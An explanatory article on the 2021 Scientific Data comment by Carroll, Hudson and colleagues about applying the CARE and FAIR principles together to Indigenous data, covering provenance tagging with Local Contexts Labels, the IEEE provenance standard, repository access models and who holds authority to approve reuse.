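# Maui Hudson and co-authors on putting the CARE and FAIR principles into practice together

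## What the 2021 paper proposes

FAIR and CARE are two sets of principles for people who collect, store and reuse data. Under the FAIR principles, published in 2016, scientific data in general should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The CARE principles, published in 2019, cover data about Indigenous Peoples and stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures*, a six-page comment in the journal Scientific Data, Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021) set out how the same data might meet both. In their view, software should be able to find and reuse Indigenous data easily, and the peoples concerned should govern that use.

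The background to the paper is open science, whose supporters want researchers to publish the data behind their results so that other people can check and reuse them. Governments have largely agreed. The European Council and the G7 both made open science and the reuse of research data a priority, as Mons, Neylon and colleagues (2017) note in *Cloudy, increasingly FAIR*. But most Indigenous data are held by non-Indigenous governments, institutions and agencies, according to Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020) in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. The pressure to share therefore falls on holders who may never have dealt with the people the data describe.

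In genetics, for example, the US National Institutes of Health requires the researchers it funds to deposit de-identified genomic data in federal databases, except where tribal law does not permit broad sharing. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2022) report in *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* that some journal editors have nonetheless asked researchers to deposit data they had agreed with a tribe not to share.

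Indigenous data are data, information or knowledge, in any format, that affect Indigenous Peoples. They include census and health records about individuals, oral histories and clan knowledge that belong to a people collectively, and information about lands, waters, resources and wildlife. A set of fish DNA sequences can count as Indigenous data even though it contains no information about people.

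Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous Peoples to control data about their peoples, lands and resources. Its advocates draw on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Indigenous data governance means the rules and bodies a people uses to exercise that right, such as a tribal research code or a review board.

### FAIR, and why it does not mean open

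The FAIR principles are meant to make data machine-actionable, meaning that software can find and act on them with little or no human help. Each letter in FAIR stands for one part of that aim.

Findable data have a permanent identifier and good metadata, which describe who collected the data, where, and on what terms. A spreadsheet that a journal posts at an unstable link, as a supplement to an article, is not findable in this sense. Accessible data come with a stated procedure for getting them. A hospital can keep patient records closed and still comply if it publishes how to apply for them. Interoperable data use common formats and vocabularies, so that a researcher can combine two biology databases without working out whether the same symbol means the same thing in each. Reusable data have a clear licence and a record of their provenance, which covers where they came from, how they moved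 and how people changed them.

The FAIR principles don't oblige anyone to give data away. Mons and several of his co-authors helped write them, and they read the A as "Accessible under well defined conditions". They list personal privacy, national security and competitiveness as legitimate reasons for closing off data that the public paid for. In the 2021 comment, Carroll and colleagues distinguish FAIR from open data slightly differently. They treat FAIR as a technical matter of lowering the barriers between datasets, and openness as a legal matter of the rights attached to the data. A closed dataset can be FAIR, and an open one can fall short if, for example, nobody can find it.

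For Indigenous data, the difficulty is who sets the conditions for access. Mons and colleagues leave access "entirely at the discretion of the data owner" and say the FAIR principles deliberately leave aside the ethics of openness. A university or agency that holds the data will usually act as the owner, so it can make a dataset fully FAIR without asking the people the data describe. Mons and colleagues also hold that data are most FAIR when anyone may reuse them. A people that closes its records for good reasons would therefore comply with FAIR but have its data rated as less FAIR than open data.

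### What CARE adds

Carroll and Maui Hudson, a researcher at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, organised the workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018 that produced the first draft of CARE. They brought an analysis of nine existing frameworks, including FAIR, the Open Data Charter and principles from Māori, Aboriginal, First Nations, Métis and Inuit bodies. As Carroll and colleagues recounted in 2020, participants judged that the mainstream frameworks already covered the properties of data well enough, so they spent their time on what those frameworks lacked, the people whom data concern and the purposes data serve. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA), a network that promotes Indigenous control of data, released the finished principles in September 2019.

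The principles are abstract, but Native nations in the United States have written research rules that show what each letter can mean in practice.

Collective benefit means a people as a whole should gain from the use of its data. The Mohawk Nation of Akwesasne counts copies of the findings, co-authorship, royalties and patents among the fair returns for taking part in research.

Authority to control means that Indigenous Peoples decide how others collect, describe and use the data. They should also be able to obtain the data they need to govern themselves. Under the Navajo Nation's research code, data by and about Navajo people are their inalienable intellectual property, and the Nation oversees those data.

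Anyone who works with the data is responsible for building respectful relationships, helping communities gain the skills to manage data themselves, and accommodating Indigenous languages and worldviews. The Karuk Tribe, for example, reserves some knowledge for its rightful owners and restricts access to it during certain periods, and researchers have to follow those limits.

Ethics, the last of the CARE principles, puts the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous Peoples first at every stage and lets them weigh the harms and benefits, including future ones. For example, the Gila River Indian Community wants applicants for medical research to explain what control the community will have over later uses of data and biological material.

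Carroll and colleagues gathered these examples in 2022. All four documents are older than CARE, and the Akwesasne protocol dates from 1996, so the principles generalise demands that some peoples had already put in writing. It is less certain how widely the examples apply, because each nation's rules cover only research with that nation, and federally recognised tribes are in a stronger legal position to assert authority over their data than other tribes.

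### Where the comment came from

The 2021 comment grew out of the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation in which researchers and data managers agree on common practices. One of its groups had produced CARE, and another had spent 18 months on a shared set of indicators for judging how FAIR a dataset is. The two groups held joint online sessions on 7 April and 12 November 2020, and the comment develops their discussion. It is a proposal and includes no experiment, and the authors describe their recommendations as preliminary.

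The paper's five authors come from both the CARE and FAIR communities. Stephanie Russo Carroll works at the University of Arizona, in the Native Nations Institute and the college of public health. Hudson was at the University of Waikato's Te Kotahi Research Institute. Keith Russell was at the Australian Research Data Commons, Shelley Stall at the American Geophysical Union, and Edit Herczog at Vision & Values in Brussels.

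Hudson had long been involved with CARE. GIDA's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* names him and Carroll as co-leads of the drafting. He was also senior author of the 2020 paper that formally set out the principles, and its contribution statement describes him as "significantly involved" in drafting them. The 2021 comment has no such statement, so its arguments should be attributed to all five authors. Carroll and Hudson declared their part in creating CARE as a competing interest, and Stall declared that her employer promotes both sets of principles. When the authors call FAIR and CARE complementary, they are partly defending principles that some of them helped create.

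### Scarcity, abundance and the first figure

Carroll and colleagues see a "paradox of scarcity and abundance" in Indigenous data. Indigenous Peoples have little data that they can control and consult and that fits their rights and interests, while others hold a great deal of data about them, often buried in larger collections, mislabelled and hard to find. A tribe could appear in thousands of records across dozens of archives and still lack the figures it needs to plan a clinic. They also stress that this buried data falls short of FAIR as well as CARE, which gives supporters of both a reason to work on it together.

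The comment's first figure shows the range of ways FAIR and CARE might apply to a dataset. Many datasets are on their way to being FAIR, but their managers have taken no active steps towards CARE. Tribal databases and Indigenous content management systems do follow CARE. In Mukurtu, for example, communities keep material under protocols that match their own values. But most of these collections are not FAIR, and they need richer metadata before outside software could make much use of them.

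Hudson and co-authors cite New Zealand's Integrated Data Infrastructure, a research database run by the national statistics agency, as a case that they believe satisfies both CARE and FAIR. Its access protocol, Ngā Tikanga Paihere, is based on Māori concepts. However, they did not measure any of these systems, so the figure is best read as an illustration of their argument.

### The four recommendations

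The first recommendation is to make Indigenous data, both old and new, FAIR. Communities that hold their own collections could try out the existing FAIR indicators on them. Hybrid datasets, which mix Indigenous and non-Indigenous data, need more work because software must be able to read where the Indigenous part came from and whom to ask for permission to use it. Hudson and co-authors also want the holders of these datasets to write their policies jointly with Indigenous researchers and communities.

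Next, Carroll and colleagues want people who work with data to learn about CARE before they handle any Indigenous data. They want to prevent misuse, but they find it equally regrettable when researchers leave Indigenous data out because the records lack provenance or because dealing with an Indigenous community looks like extra work. Whatever others build with the data then omits the people concerned, and the results are biased. Carroll and colleagues therefore differ from anyone who would protect Indigenous data simply by restricting access.

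Third, CARE needs its own criteria and tools. Years of consultation turned the FAIR principles into agreed indicators, and the authors think the same process could work for CARE. Until then, a repository that wants to comply with CARE must work from its principles without a checklist.

Under the final recommendation, other groups with collective interests, such as minorities, professions or consumers, could borrow from the Indigenous design. The authors ask them to wait, though, so that CARE can mature first among the peoples who created it.

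A second figure in the comment shows the work spread across the stages of the data lifecycle, from planning and collection to storage, access and reuse.

| Stage | What the authors propose | How clear they find it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Define cultural metadata, which name the community and its conditions for use; record provenance | Clear actions available |
| Stewardship | Use appropriate governance models; make the data FAIR | Clear actions available |
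| Data community | Implement CARE | "Less clear" |
| Applications | Use FAIR together with CARE | "Less clear" |

A single research team or repository can act on the first two rows. The last two concern data already circulating among many users, with no single holder in charge, which may be why the authors hesitate over them.

### How well the two sets fit together

The table lists making data FAIR as one step in practising CARE. This is the best argument for calling the two complementary, because people cannot govern data that they do not know exist. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) apply the point to New Zealand in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*. They write that universities there have no internal means of tracking the Māori research data they hold, so neither the universities nor Māori can account for those data or govern them.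 The paper is conceptual and includes no audit to support this claim. But its argument is consistent with an early observation from the Earth Science Information Partners, a network that was drafting guidance for repositories in 2021. The network's members found that good documentation, of the kind FAIR calls for, made data easier to manage under CARE.

CARE and FAIR fit together less closely when it comes to checking compliance. A researcher working alone can usually assess whether a dataset is FAIR, as a technical exercise, just before releasing it. Software can do much of this work. According to *The Dataset Friction Framework* (2026), automated tools such as F-UJI now evaluate FAIR compliance at scale, although separate assessments of the same dataset sometimes disagree. Carroll and colleagues say that CARE requires engagement with people about the cultural, ethical, legal and social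 sides of an intended use. A community might therefore welcome one use of a dataset and refuse another, so no score attached to the file could establish in advance which uses are acceptable.

Engagement is also slow. Imperial College London's *Understanding the CARE Principles* suggests that CARE remains obscure partly because trust takes time to build, while researchers face fixed funding cycles, insecure contracts and pressure to publish. These pressures give research groups a strong incentive to implement FAIR first and postpone CARE.

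That matters because visibility can do harm. The Smithsonian Institution recognised in a 2019 directive on its digital collections that some material may threaten a community's privacy and wellbeing once outsiders see it. Even a detailed catalogue entry for such material could reveal too much. Brown and colleagues answer that findability should mean transparency on terms that Māori define. This is sensible, but it makes findability depend on conversations that researchers can skip under FAIR.

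Carroll and colleagues call CARE a "required dimension" of open and FAIR data. Yet repositories could begin acting on their first recommendation at once, using existing indicators, while the third called for developing criteria that did not yet exist. An institution that followed the recommendations in order could make Indigenous data much easier to find before anyone had settled who may use them. Their safeguard is a condition that hybrid datasets should carry a record of origin and information on who can give or refuse permission.

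## Recording where Indigenous data come from

A repository can't ask a people for permission until it knows that it holds their data, so it first needs the record of origin that Carroll and colleagues want for hybrid datasets. Researchers can record the origin of new data as they collect it, but somebody has to reconstruct it for older data.

### Finding the data

The New York Botanical Garden's herbarium, a collection of preserved plants, has over 20,000 specimens from Australia, some dating from the beginning of colonisation. The records include the collector, the species and sometimes field notes, but not whose Country a specimen came from. (Country is the word Aboriginal people use for the lands and waters they belong to.) As a result, people can't search the records by Country to find plants from their own people's land.

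An Aboriginal-led project tested several kinds of geospatial analysis to propose which First Nation or Nations each record relates to, according to SciDataCon's *The CARE Data Maturity model in practice* (2025). The conference abstract gives no success rate. Matching records by location is likely to be difficult, because an early collector may have noted only a district or a river, and the territories of neighbouring nations can overlap. A proposed match is therefore best checked with the nation.

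New Zealand's universities may have the same problem across all their holdings. Brown and colleagues argue that the universities can't track the Māori research data they hold, and summarise a 2023 report by Sterling and colleagues on the country's research data. That report found that researchers often managed data less well than expected, and that data connected to Māori frequently fell short of CARE. Brown and colleagues also want metadata to record whakapapa, the genealogical ties between data, people and places, so map coordinates alone would not be enough.

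Software can help to search text. Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026), in *IKTRACE*, analysed 417 documents about the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages, using a list of nine subject areas developed with Inuit partners. One of their tools picked out more than 100,000 names and terms, and an expert who reviewed a fifth of them accepted about 95% of those. This suggests that the tool wrongly picked out few terms, but it doesn't show how many it missed. The team had also chosen documents related to Indigenous Knowledge, so finding a few relevant records in a large general archive, the situation Carroll and colleagues describe, is probably harder.

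### Labels and Notices

Once someone has identified the data, the record needs a place for the community's own account of them. *Indigenous Metadata Bundle Communiqué* (Taitingfong, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), which Hudson co-wrote, describes Indigenous metadata as covering cultural context, data protections and ownership. The most developed tool for attaching such information is a set of digital tags from Local Contexts, a non-profit organisation. Jane Anderson of New York University co-founded the organisation, and Hudson sits on its council and advises it on strategy.

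There are two kinds of tags. Traditional Knowledge (TK) tags are for cultural material, such as photographs and recordings. Biocultural (BC) tags are for genetic resources and for biological and genomic data. For both kinds, researchers and institutions apply Notices, and communities apply Labels.

In practice, a tag usually reaches a record in the following way:

1. A researcher or institution attaches a Notice. A BC Notice discloses that Indigenous people may have rights or interests in the samples. The "Open to Collaborate" Notice is more general and signals that an institution is willing to work with communities.
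2. The institution notifies the community through the Local Contexts Hub, an online service.
3. The community decides whether to add Labels, and adapts their wording to its own rules.
4. The repository stores the Labels in its metadata. Each has a permanent identifier, so other databases can link to it.

Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, in *Recognizing Indigenous Interests*, a policy brief from 2024, explain when a community might choose each of six BC Labels.

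| Label | What the community states with it |
|---|---|
| BC Provenance | It has a significant relationship with, and responsibility for, the species or material |
| BC Consent Verified | Conditions of consent are in place |
| BC Research Use | Others may use the data for unspecified research, but this is not permission to commercialise them |
| BC Multiple Communities | Other communities share responsibility for the area |
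| BC Outreach | Others may use the data only for educational outreach |
| BC Open to Commercialization | It wants to be a primary party to any commercial negotiations |

The 2021 comment calls the TK Labels "extra-legal", meaning that they work outside the law. Anderson came to this work after seeing how copyright affected Indigenous communities in Australia. In the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025), Anderson recalls non-Indigenous people becoming the copyright holders of Indigenous Peoples' photographs, films, sound recordings and language materials. A community in that position can't license a recording, because somebody else legally owns it, but the community can still label it if the institution holding it cooperates.

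The weakness of this approach is that Labels can inform well-meaning researchers but can't prevent misuse. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, Labels create ethical obligations but no legal ones, and a company that finds a labelled sequence in an open database may decide not to contact the community. Legal duties have to come from treaties and national laws. The Labels also don't track what happens to data after download.

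Several institutions have nonetheless adopted the tags on a large scale. Manaaki Whenua Landcare Research in New Zealand has applied BC Notices and Labels to almost 700,000 records of biological specimens, and Māori communities can filter the collections by territory on a map. In Maine, tribal historic preservation officers receive a notification when a university programme samples environmental DNA (the traces that organisms leave in water or soil) on their lands, and they can then add Labels. Anderson and colleagues present both cases as examples of good practice, but they don't report whether a tag has changed what any later user did.

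### Sequence databases and benefit sharing

In their 2021 comment, Carroll and colleagues had particular hopes for genetics. The Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity, requires people who use genetic resources to share the benefits fairly with those who provide them. Carroll and colleagues noted that the protocol didn't cover digital sequence information, the genetic code that scientists read from a sample and store as data, partly because it was hard to track where sequences came from and how people reused them. They expected Labels in genomic databases, or in metadata databases such as GEOME, to demonstrate how provenance could support benefit sharing.

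GEOME, which stores descriptions of biological samples, has since adopted the tags. A 2009 expedition to the Pacific island of Moorea collected more than 50,000 samples, which the Smithsonian Institution holds. The project team has put BC Notices on all of them and notified the Attita Center, which can add Labels about consent and future use. Anderson and colleagues do not report that the center had added any by 2024, so the example shows institutions disclosing an Indigenous interest about 15 years after collection but does not yet show a community setting terms.

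The tags are less certain to reach other databases. According to the same 2024 brief, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which gathers specimen records from many collections, could not yet display the Notices on the Moorea samples. The main public sequence archives, which cooperate as the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC), had no field for Indigenous provenance. Anderson and colleagues argued that the archives only had to agree to add one, for use where the information is known.

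The archives had already shown that they could change their requirements. INSDC (2023) announced that country and collection date would become mandatory for all new sequence records by the end of 2024. A country name is useful to a government claiming benefits, but it doesn't distinguish between the many Indigenous nations within that country.

The European Reference Genome Atlas, a project to sequence the continent's species, has built Biocultural Labels and Notices into its procedures. *Biocultural Labels and Notices in the European Reference Genome Atlas* (Mc Cartney, Böhne and colleagues, 2022), a guide that Hudson co-wrote, covers which communities to notify and how to add a Notice or Label to the project's metadata form. The person responsible for a sample uploads this form before anyone uploads the sequence, according to the workflow in Local Contexts' *Guidance documentation for implementing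 the Traditional Knowledge and Biocultural Labels*. The researcher therefore has to consider Indigenous interests while there is still time to contact a community.

Governments chose a form of benefit sharing that depends much less on knowing where data come from. In December 2022, the parties to the biodiversity convention set up a multilateral mechanism for sequence data because they had concluded that tracking all of it wasn't feasible. The mechanism's Cali Fund, which dates from 2024, asks companies that use sequence data to pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of turnover, whichever sequences they use. But contributions are voluntary, and by 20 October 2026 the fund had collected only US$7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). At that month's conference in Armenia, the president proposed keeping the rates and setting up a working group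 to develop the mechanism further, in a draft decision titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (Convention on Biological Diversity).

Anderson and colleagues still see a role for Labels here. Provenance could help determine how the fund divides its money, and a company that can see a community's name can approach it directly. Labels may also be useful for patents. A treaty agreed at the World Intellectual Property Organization in May 2024 requires patent applicants to disclose the country of origin of genetic resources, and the Indigenous people who provided any associated traditional knowledge, if known. Patent offices could use Labels to check these disclosures, although the treaty doesn't specifically mention sequence data. For now, some databases have the tags but there is little money to share, so the hope that the authors expressed in 2021 remains largely unfulfilled.

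### The 2025 provenance standard

If databases record provenance in different ways, the information may be lost when data move between them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, has tried to address this with IEEE 2890-2025, *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data*. The IEEE authorised the project in June 2020, approved the text on 10 September 2025 and published it on 14 November (IEEE, 2025).

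The document sets out common parameters for describing the provenance of Indigenous data and embedding it digitally. IEEE lists the questions it is meant to settle:

- what counts as provenance
- when, where and how to disclose it
- what format to use
- what limits there are on recognising it

Provenance information should link data to people and place, and keep the data identifiable as Indigenous over the long term. It should also help Indigenous Peoples take part in decisions about current and future uses and, where appropriate, share in the benefits. Recording only the place of origin would not be enough for all of this, because someone who wants to reuse the data also has to know which people to approach.

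The standard applies to historical collections as well as new data, and to uses outside research. Baker (2025) reports in *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard* that the standard's term "data actors" includes devices, applications, systems and organisations as well as individual people. The humans in charge are responsible for how the machines handle data, including whether they record provenance. If a program copied the herbarium's records into an AI training set and dropped the field naming the First Nation, the program's operators would be responsible for the loss.

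However, "answerable" has a limited meaning here, because an IEEE recommended practice describes a preferred way of working that repositories are not required to follow. Carroll, who chaired the working group, calls provenance a first step. She expects the standard to give Indigenous nations something to cite when they assert their rights, and to give institutions a basis for their own policies. Its practical effect will depend on whether funders, journals and repositories require it.

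The drafters consulted Indigenous Peoples. GIDA's *IEEE Provenance* describes two webinars on the draft, in April and June 2023, and says the alliance checked that people giving feedback were Indigenous or authorised to represent an Indigenous community. Users normally pay for IEEE standards, but this one is free for at least its first year.

Hudson's role in the standard is less clear. The Native Nations Institute names Carroll as chair of the working group, Anderson as vice chair, Randy Akee as secretary and Camille Callison as chair of its Indigenous caucus, but does not list Hudson as an officer. He appears with those four as a presenter in the institute's *The World’s First Indigenous Data Standard* (2026), a webinar about how the standard came about. This suggests that he was involved and supports the result, but not that he led the work.

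### What a repository has to store

A repository also needs a place to store all this information. *Earth Science Data Repositories* (O’Brien, Duerr and colleagues, 2024), which Hudson co-authored, divides this work into tasks for repository staff.

Tracking provenance includes following where data go after release, which lets a community check whether users are keeping to an agreement. This tracking after release is the hardest part for a single repository to manage, because it depends on other repositories and on researchers linking back to the data they used. O'Brien and colleagues suggest building on PROV, a web standard for describing the history of data.

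Agreements and permits should be kept with the data. A repository can include them in the download or put permanent links to archived copies in the metadata. Otherwise, a researcher who finds the dataset ten years later may not know that an agreement exists.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend recording terms of use in the fields that already hold licences and usage conditions for other data. Software already reads those fields and would probably miss a new one, although using them may seem to undervalue Indigenous conditions. The web page for a dataset should clearly display the Labels, proper uses and limitations, even when the data themselves are closed.

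Some communities need their own tools, such as a map viewer in their language, and these tools often depend on metadata that reflect the community's worldview and values. O'Brien and colleagues knew of no metadata standard with clear fields for this kind of information. They name PREMIS, a standard for digital preservation, and ODRL, a standard for permissions, as possible starting points, but are unsure whether either can be fully adapted. They want Indigenous organisations to define the fields so that outsiders don't impose their own categories.

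There has been some progress in recording where Indigenous data come from. Australia's Indigenous Data Network maintains a formal metadata model. Car (2022) built the model in *IDN Catalogue Profile* by extending schema.org, a common vocabulary for describing things on the web, and the PROV standard. The network updated the model in February 2026.

### An invented example: 1,000 river samples

Suppose that a university team collects 1,000 water samples along a river and sequences the fish DNA in each one. The team took 120 of the samples from the waters of one Indigenous nation, here called Nation A, and the other 880 from elsewhere on the river. A repository publishes all 1,000 as a single dataset. The river, the nation and every detail below are invented, but the record for one of the 120 samples might look like this:

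| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Sample 0417, with a permanent link |
| Collection | 14 June 2023, university field team |
| Place | Lower river, with coordinates rounded to protect a fishing site |
| Indigenous provenance | Waters of Nation A |
| Basis for that entry | Nation A's environment office confirmed it |
| Agreement | Link to an archived copy of the research agreement |
| Labels | BC Provenance and BC Research Use, with links to Nation A's own wording |
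| Terms of use | Research allowed; no permission for commercial use |
| Contact | Nation A's data office |
| History | Sequenced in July 2023; the team removed poor-quality readings in August |
| Later uses | Links to derived datasets and papers |

The entry that records the basis for the provenance matters because a nation's confirmation is much better evidence than a match on a map. If the repository had only a map match, it could record that and attach a Notice until Nation A replied.

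Putting one tag on the whole dataset would be much quicker, but here Nation A's Labels would be wrong for 880 of the 1,000 samples. They would direct researchers to a nation with no connection to those samples, and could obscure the claims of another nation upstream. A single tag can work when all the material comes from one place, as with the Moorea samples.

A vaguer tag, such as "some of these samples come from Indigenous waters", would be accurate but not much use. A researcher who downloaded 100 samples at random would get about 12 from Nation A's waters, with no way of telling which. The chance of getting none is less than three in a million, so almost every user would have to investigate. Someone who copied those 100 rows into another database might also lose the tag, because it was attached to the original dataset and not to the rows.

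With a tag on each sample, software can separate the 120 from the 880 and show the right conditions for each. The tags don't determine what should happen when a researcher combines all 1,000 samples into one result, such as a map of fish populations along the river. Anderson and colleagues leave that decision to the researcher. They suggest that acknowledging the Labels in the published work may be appropriate, and they expect the research community to develop standard ways of doing so.

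## Finding who decides and handling permission

Even if every sample has the right tag, anyone who wants to reuse the data still has to find out whom to ask for permission. Carroll and colleagues use the term "decision point" for the person or body that can allow or refuse use of Indigenous data, and they want hybrid datasets to identify it in a form software can read.

To meet this request, someone has to identify the right authority, the metadata have to include that authority's terms, and the repository has to enforce the authority's decision. A Label can identify a community and state its terms, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the data.

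### Choices for access

The least restrictive choice is to leave the data open and attach conditions. This suits data such as daily weather records, which communities mainly need in a usable form, according to O’Brien and colleagues. It protects sensitive data poorly, because even a repository that added legally binding terms would need a way to detect violations.

A repository can also blur the data, for example by making the location of a sacred site less precise. Conservation biologists often do this with records of endangered species. Most users can then work without asking for permission, although those who need exact locations still have to ask.

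Another option is to withhold part of the data, as in *Population genomics of the critically endangered kākāpō*, a study of a New Zealand parrot. The assembled genome is in a public database, but researchers have to apply for the modern sequences of individual birds. A committee of the Department of Conservation and Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu, a Māori tribal body, manages access. Some restrictions are harder to program than an ordinary embargo, which ends on a fixed date. A community may reserve material for one sex or one family, or close it at certain times of year.

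For more sensitive data, a repository can require approval for each request. The Aotearoa Genomic Data Repository, which Te Aika, Liggins and colleagues (2023) describe in *Aotearoa genomic data repository*, holds non-human genomic data from New Zealand and releases a dataset only if its Māori guardians agree. *The Complete Chromosome‐Level Genome and Mitogenome Assembly of Seriola lalandi lalandi*, a study of the yellowtail kingfish, names Patuharakeke Te Iwi Trust as the guardian that gives permission. This arrangement covers all three jobs, but only for the copy in that repository. Researchers who sequenced DNA from a moa, an extinct bird, deposited the data there and also in GenBank, an open database, where anyone can download them.

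The most drastic option is to return the data. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2022 that some tribal laws in the United States require researchers to hand over all data at the end of a study. A repository that returns data has to send the files and metadata to the community, delete its copies and backups, and redirect the old permanent links to a notice. It also has to notify catalogues that list the dataset. It can't recall copies that users have already downloaded.

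### Who decides in two existing systems

*Gwich’in Nąįį Googindì’ K’ìt / Gwich'in Place Names Atlas* (Gilbert, Williams and colleagues, 2017) maps Gwich'in place names and stories from Alaska, the Yukon and the surrounding area. It is online but closed to the public. Anyone who wants access must email user services at ELOKA, an Arctic data programme at the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. Staff forward the request to the community for approval (O'Brien and colleagues).

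The community therefore decides, and the data centre enforces its decision by denying access to everyone else. But the atlas's public page lists only the programme's email address, so software could find the help desk but not the people who decide.

New Zealand's Integrated Data Infrastructure is a harder case. It links de-identified records about people from many government agencies, so a single project could involve members of many iwi (tribes). Stats NZ, the statistics agency, and Hudson developed Ngā Tikanga Paihere in 2018 to guide the use of these data. The published guidelines, Stats NZ's *Ngā Tikanga Paihere* (2020), draw on ten Māori concepts. Among other things, Stats NZ expects applicants to:

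- know how to work with the data in culturally appropriate ways
- establish suitable relationships with communities before substantive research begins
- explain how they are accountable to those communities, for example with letters of support
- identify sensitivities in the data, including privacy risks for families and identifiable groups

The guidelines apply in full to projects that focus directly on Māori. Stats NZ also uses them for research on other marginalised groups.

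A Stats NZ unit examines each application, and recommendations for approval go to the Government Statistician, a state official. Communities can advise, support or object, but the guidelines don't give them a veto. Under the guidelines, researchers should keep engaging with groups that oppose a project, which implies that the project may go ahead anyway.

Boey, Campbell-Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Just because we can, does it mean we should?*, note that Ngā Tikanga Paihere "remains a guideline". Stats NZ enforces separate rules, the Five Safes, which mostly protect the confidentiality of individuals. According to Universities NZ, organisations that use the infrastructure do have to show how they apply Ngā Tikanga Paihere. But Boey and colleagues conclude that Māori control over how these data are collected, stored and accessed is still an aspiration.

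This weakens one of the 2021 comment's main examples. Hudson had helped develop the framework that Carroll and colleagues cited as consistent with CARE, so their assessment wasn't independent. The framework gives researchers good reasons to consult Māori, but it provides much less authority to control than the Gwich'in arrangement does.

It isn't obvious who could hold a veto over data on a whole population. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, wants collective approval, which it calls a "cultural licence", to come from bodies with a mandate from Māori. One purpose of New Zealand's *Data and Statistics Act 2022* is to provide for Māori interests in access to data for research, but a purpose clause doesn't by itself give an iwi the right to refuse access.

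### Which rules come first

A repository shouldn't apply its own reading of CARE to a people that already has rules. *CARE Directs Us Home*, a 2025 communiqué from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, gives priority to local standards and treats CARE as a minimum for all Indigenous data. The alliance reasons that local rules keep institutions accountable to the specific people who hold the rights. Carroll is one of the communiqué's 15 authors, but Hudson is not.

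In Canada, for example, a repository holding First Nations data would start with OCAP, a set of principles on ownership, control, access and possession that is older than CARE. OCAP would be the wrong set of rules for data about the Métis, a separate Indigenous people. Henry, Gabel and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada*, point out that First Nations collectively own OCAP and that applying it to other peoples violates its trademark.

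Tribal research codes in the United States show why location can't always identify who decides. The Ho-Chunk Nation's code covers research on its territory and research on materials "wherever located" if the Nation has a claim to them. Other tribes, including the Navajo Nation, extend their codes to some research that their citizens take part in elsewhere. About 78% of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live off tribal lands, so a repository that checked only where researchers collected a blood sample could miss the nation concerned. Authority over distant data is harder to enforce than to assert, though, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that research off tribal lands tests how far tribal oversight extends.

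Consent forms from individual participants may not be enough. One code that Carroll and colleagues quote requires approval from every affected community as well as every individual.

When a nation has no research code, Carroll and colleagues say that researchers, institutions and funders are responsible for working out an approval process with it. Some nations rely on a tribal college or the Indian Health Service to oversee research, so the decision may be made outside the tribal government. Under the 2025 communiqué, communities without their own data rules can use CARE as a framework for telling outsiders what they expect.

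### When the authority changes or is in dispute

The Métis National Council represented provincial Métis governments in Canada from 1983. The Manitoba Métis Federation left in 2021 over a membership dispute, and the Métis governments of Saskatchewan and British Columbia left in 2024. A repository that listed the council in 2020 as the only body that could decide on requests would now send some of them to the wrong place.

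O'Brien and colleagues don't expect repositories to settle disputes. For example, when a community wants to restrict data that a government agency has published openly, they suggest that the repository put the two in contact and preserve the data in the meantime. The same approach could work for rival Indigenous authorities, but it leaves open whether the repository should keep releasing the data during the talks. O'Brien and colleagues say the repository may need to suspend distribution where legal rights are in doubt. That seems safer for sensitive data, because a repository can't undo a release.

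A contact person may also change jobs. Further use of the data from *The genome of New Zealand trevally*, another fish study, requires consent from the iwi that acts as guardian, but the data statement gives only one researcher's email address and doesn't name the iwi. If that researcher left, a later user might not know whom to ask. The kingfish study's arrangement is more robust because it names a trust, which can outlast its staff.

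O'Brien and colleagues recommend that repositories review these roles periodically and keep a list of everyone who has or had the right to approve requests. They also want a log of approvals that nobody can alter. The repository, the community and a neutral third party could each keep a copy. If a new council asked why a company had the community's data, the log would show who had agreed and on what terms.

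### Data collected before any agreement

Many datasets have no agreement to look up. The 2025 communiqué applies CARE to these data as well as to new ones. O'Brien and colleagues write that a repository could negotiate an agreement with the community retroactively, improve the description and handling of the data, or return them. The repository has more leverage with a new deposit, because it can refuse the data until the researcher provides the necessary documents.

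Older data may need more care than recent data. Cocq (2023), in *Open science in Sámi research*, interviewed five researchers who study the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and part of Russia. Researchers in Sweden once collected Sámi remains, body measurements and photographs for racial classification. One interviewee said that "sensitive data is sensitive data, regardless of when it was collected", and another said that there is often no record of how earlier researchers worked.

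### Misuse, exclusion and the river samples

Carroll and colleagues fear that Indigenous data could be misused or excluded, and the invented river dataset shows how each could happen. Of its 1,000 samples, 120 come from the waters of Nation A, which allows research but has not given permission for commercial use.

Suppose a consultancy wants to make a map of fish populations and sell it to a hydropower company. If the repository can enforce terms for each sample, the request could work like this:

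1. The consultancy asks for all 1,000 records and states that the use is commercial.
2. Software checks the terms, releases 880 records and holds back 120. (This assumes that no other nation has a claim to the 880.)
3. The software sends the request to Nation A's data office, with the consultancy's name and purpose.
4. Nation A agrees, refuses or sets conditions, such as a free copy of the map.
5. The repository logs the answer and acts on it.

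The consultancy could avoid the wait by taking the 120 records from an open copy elsewhere, which would be misuse. Or it could drop them and make the map from the other 880.

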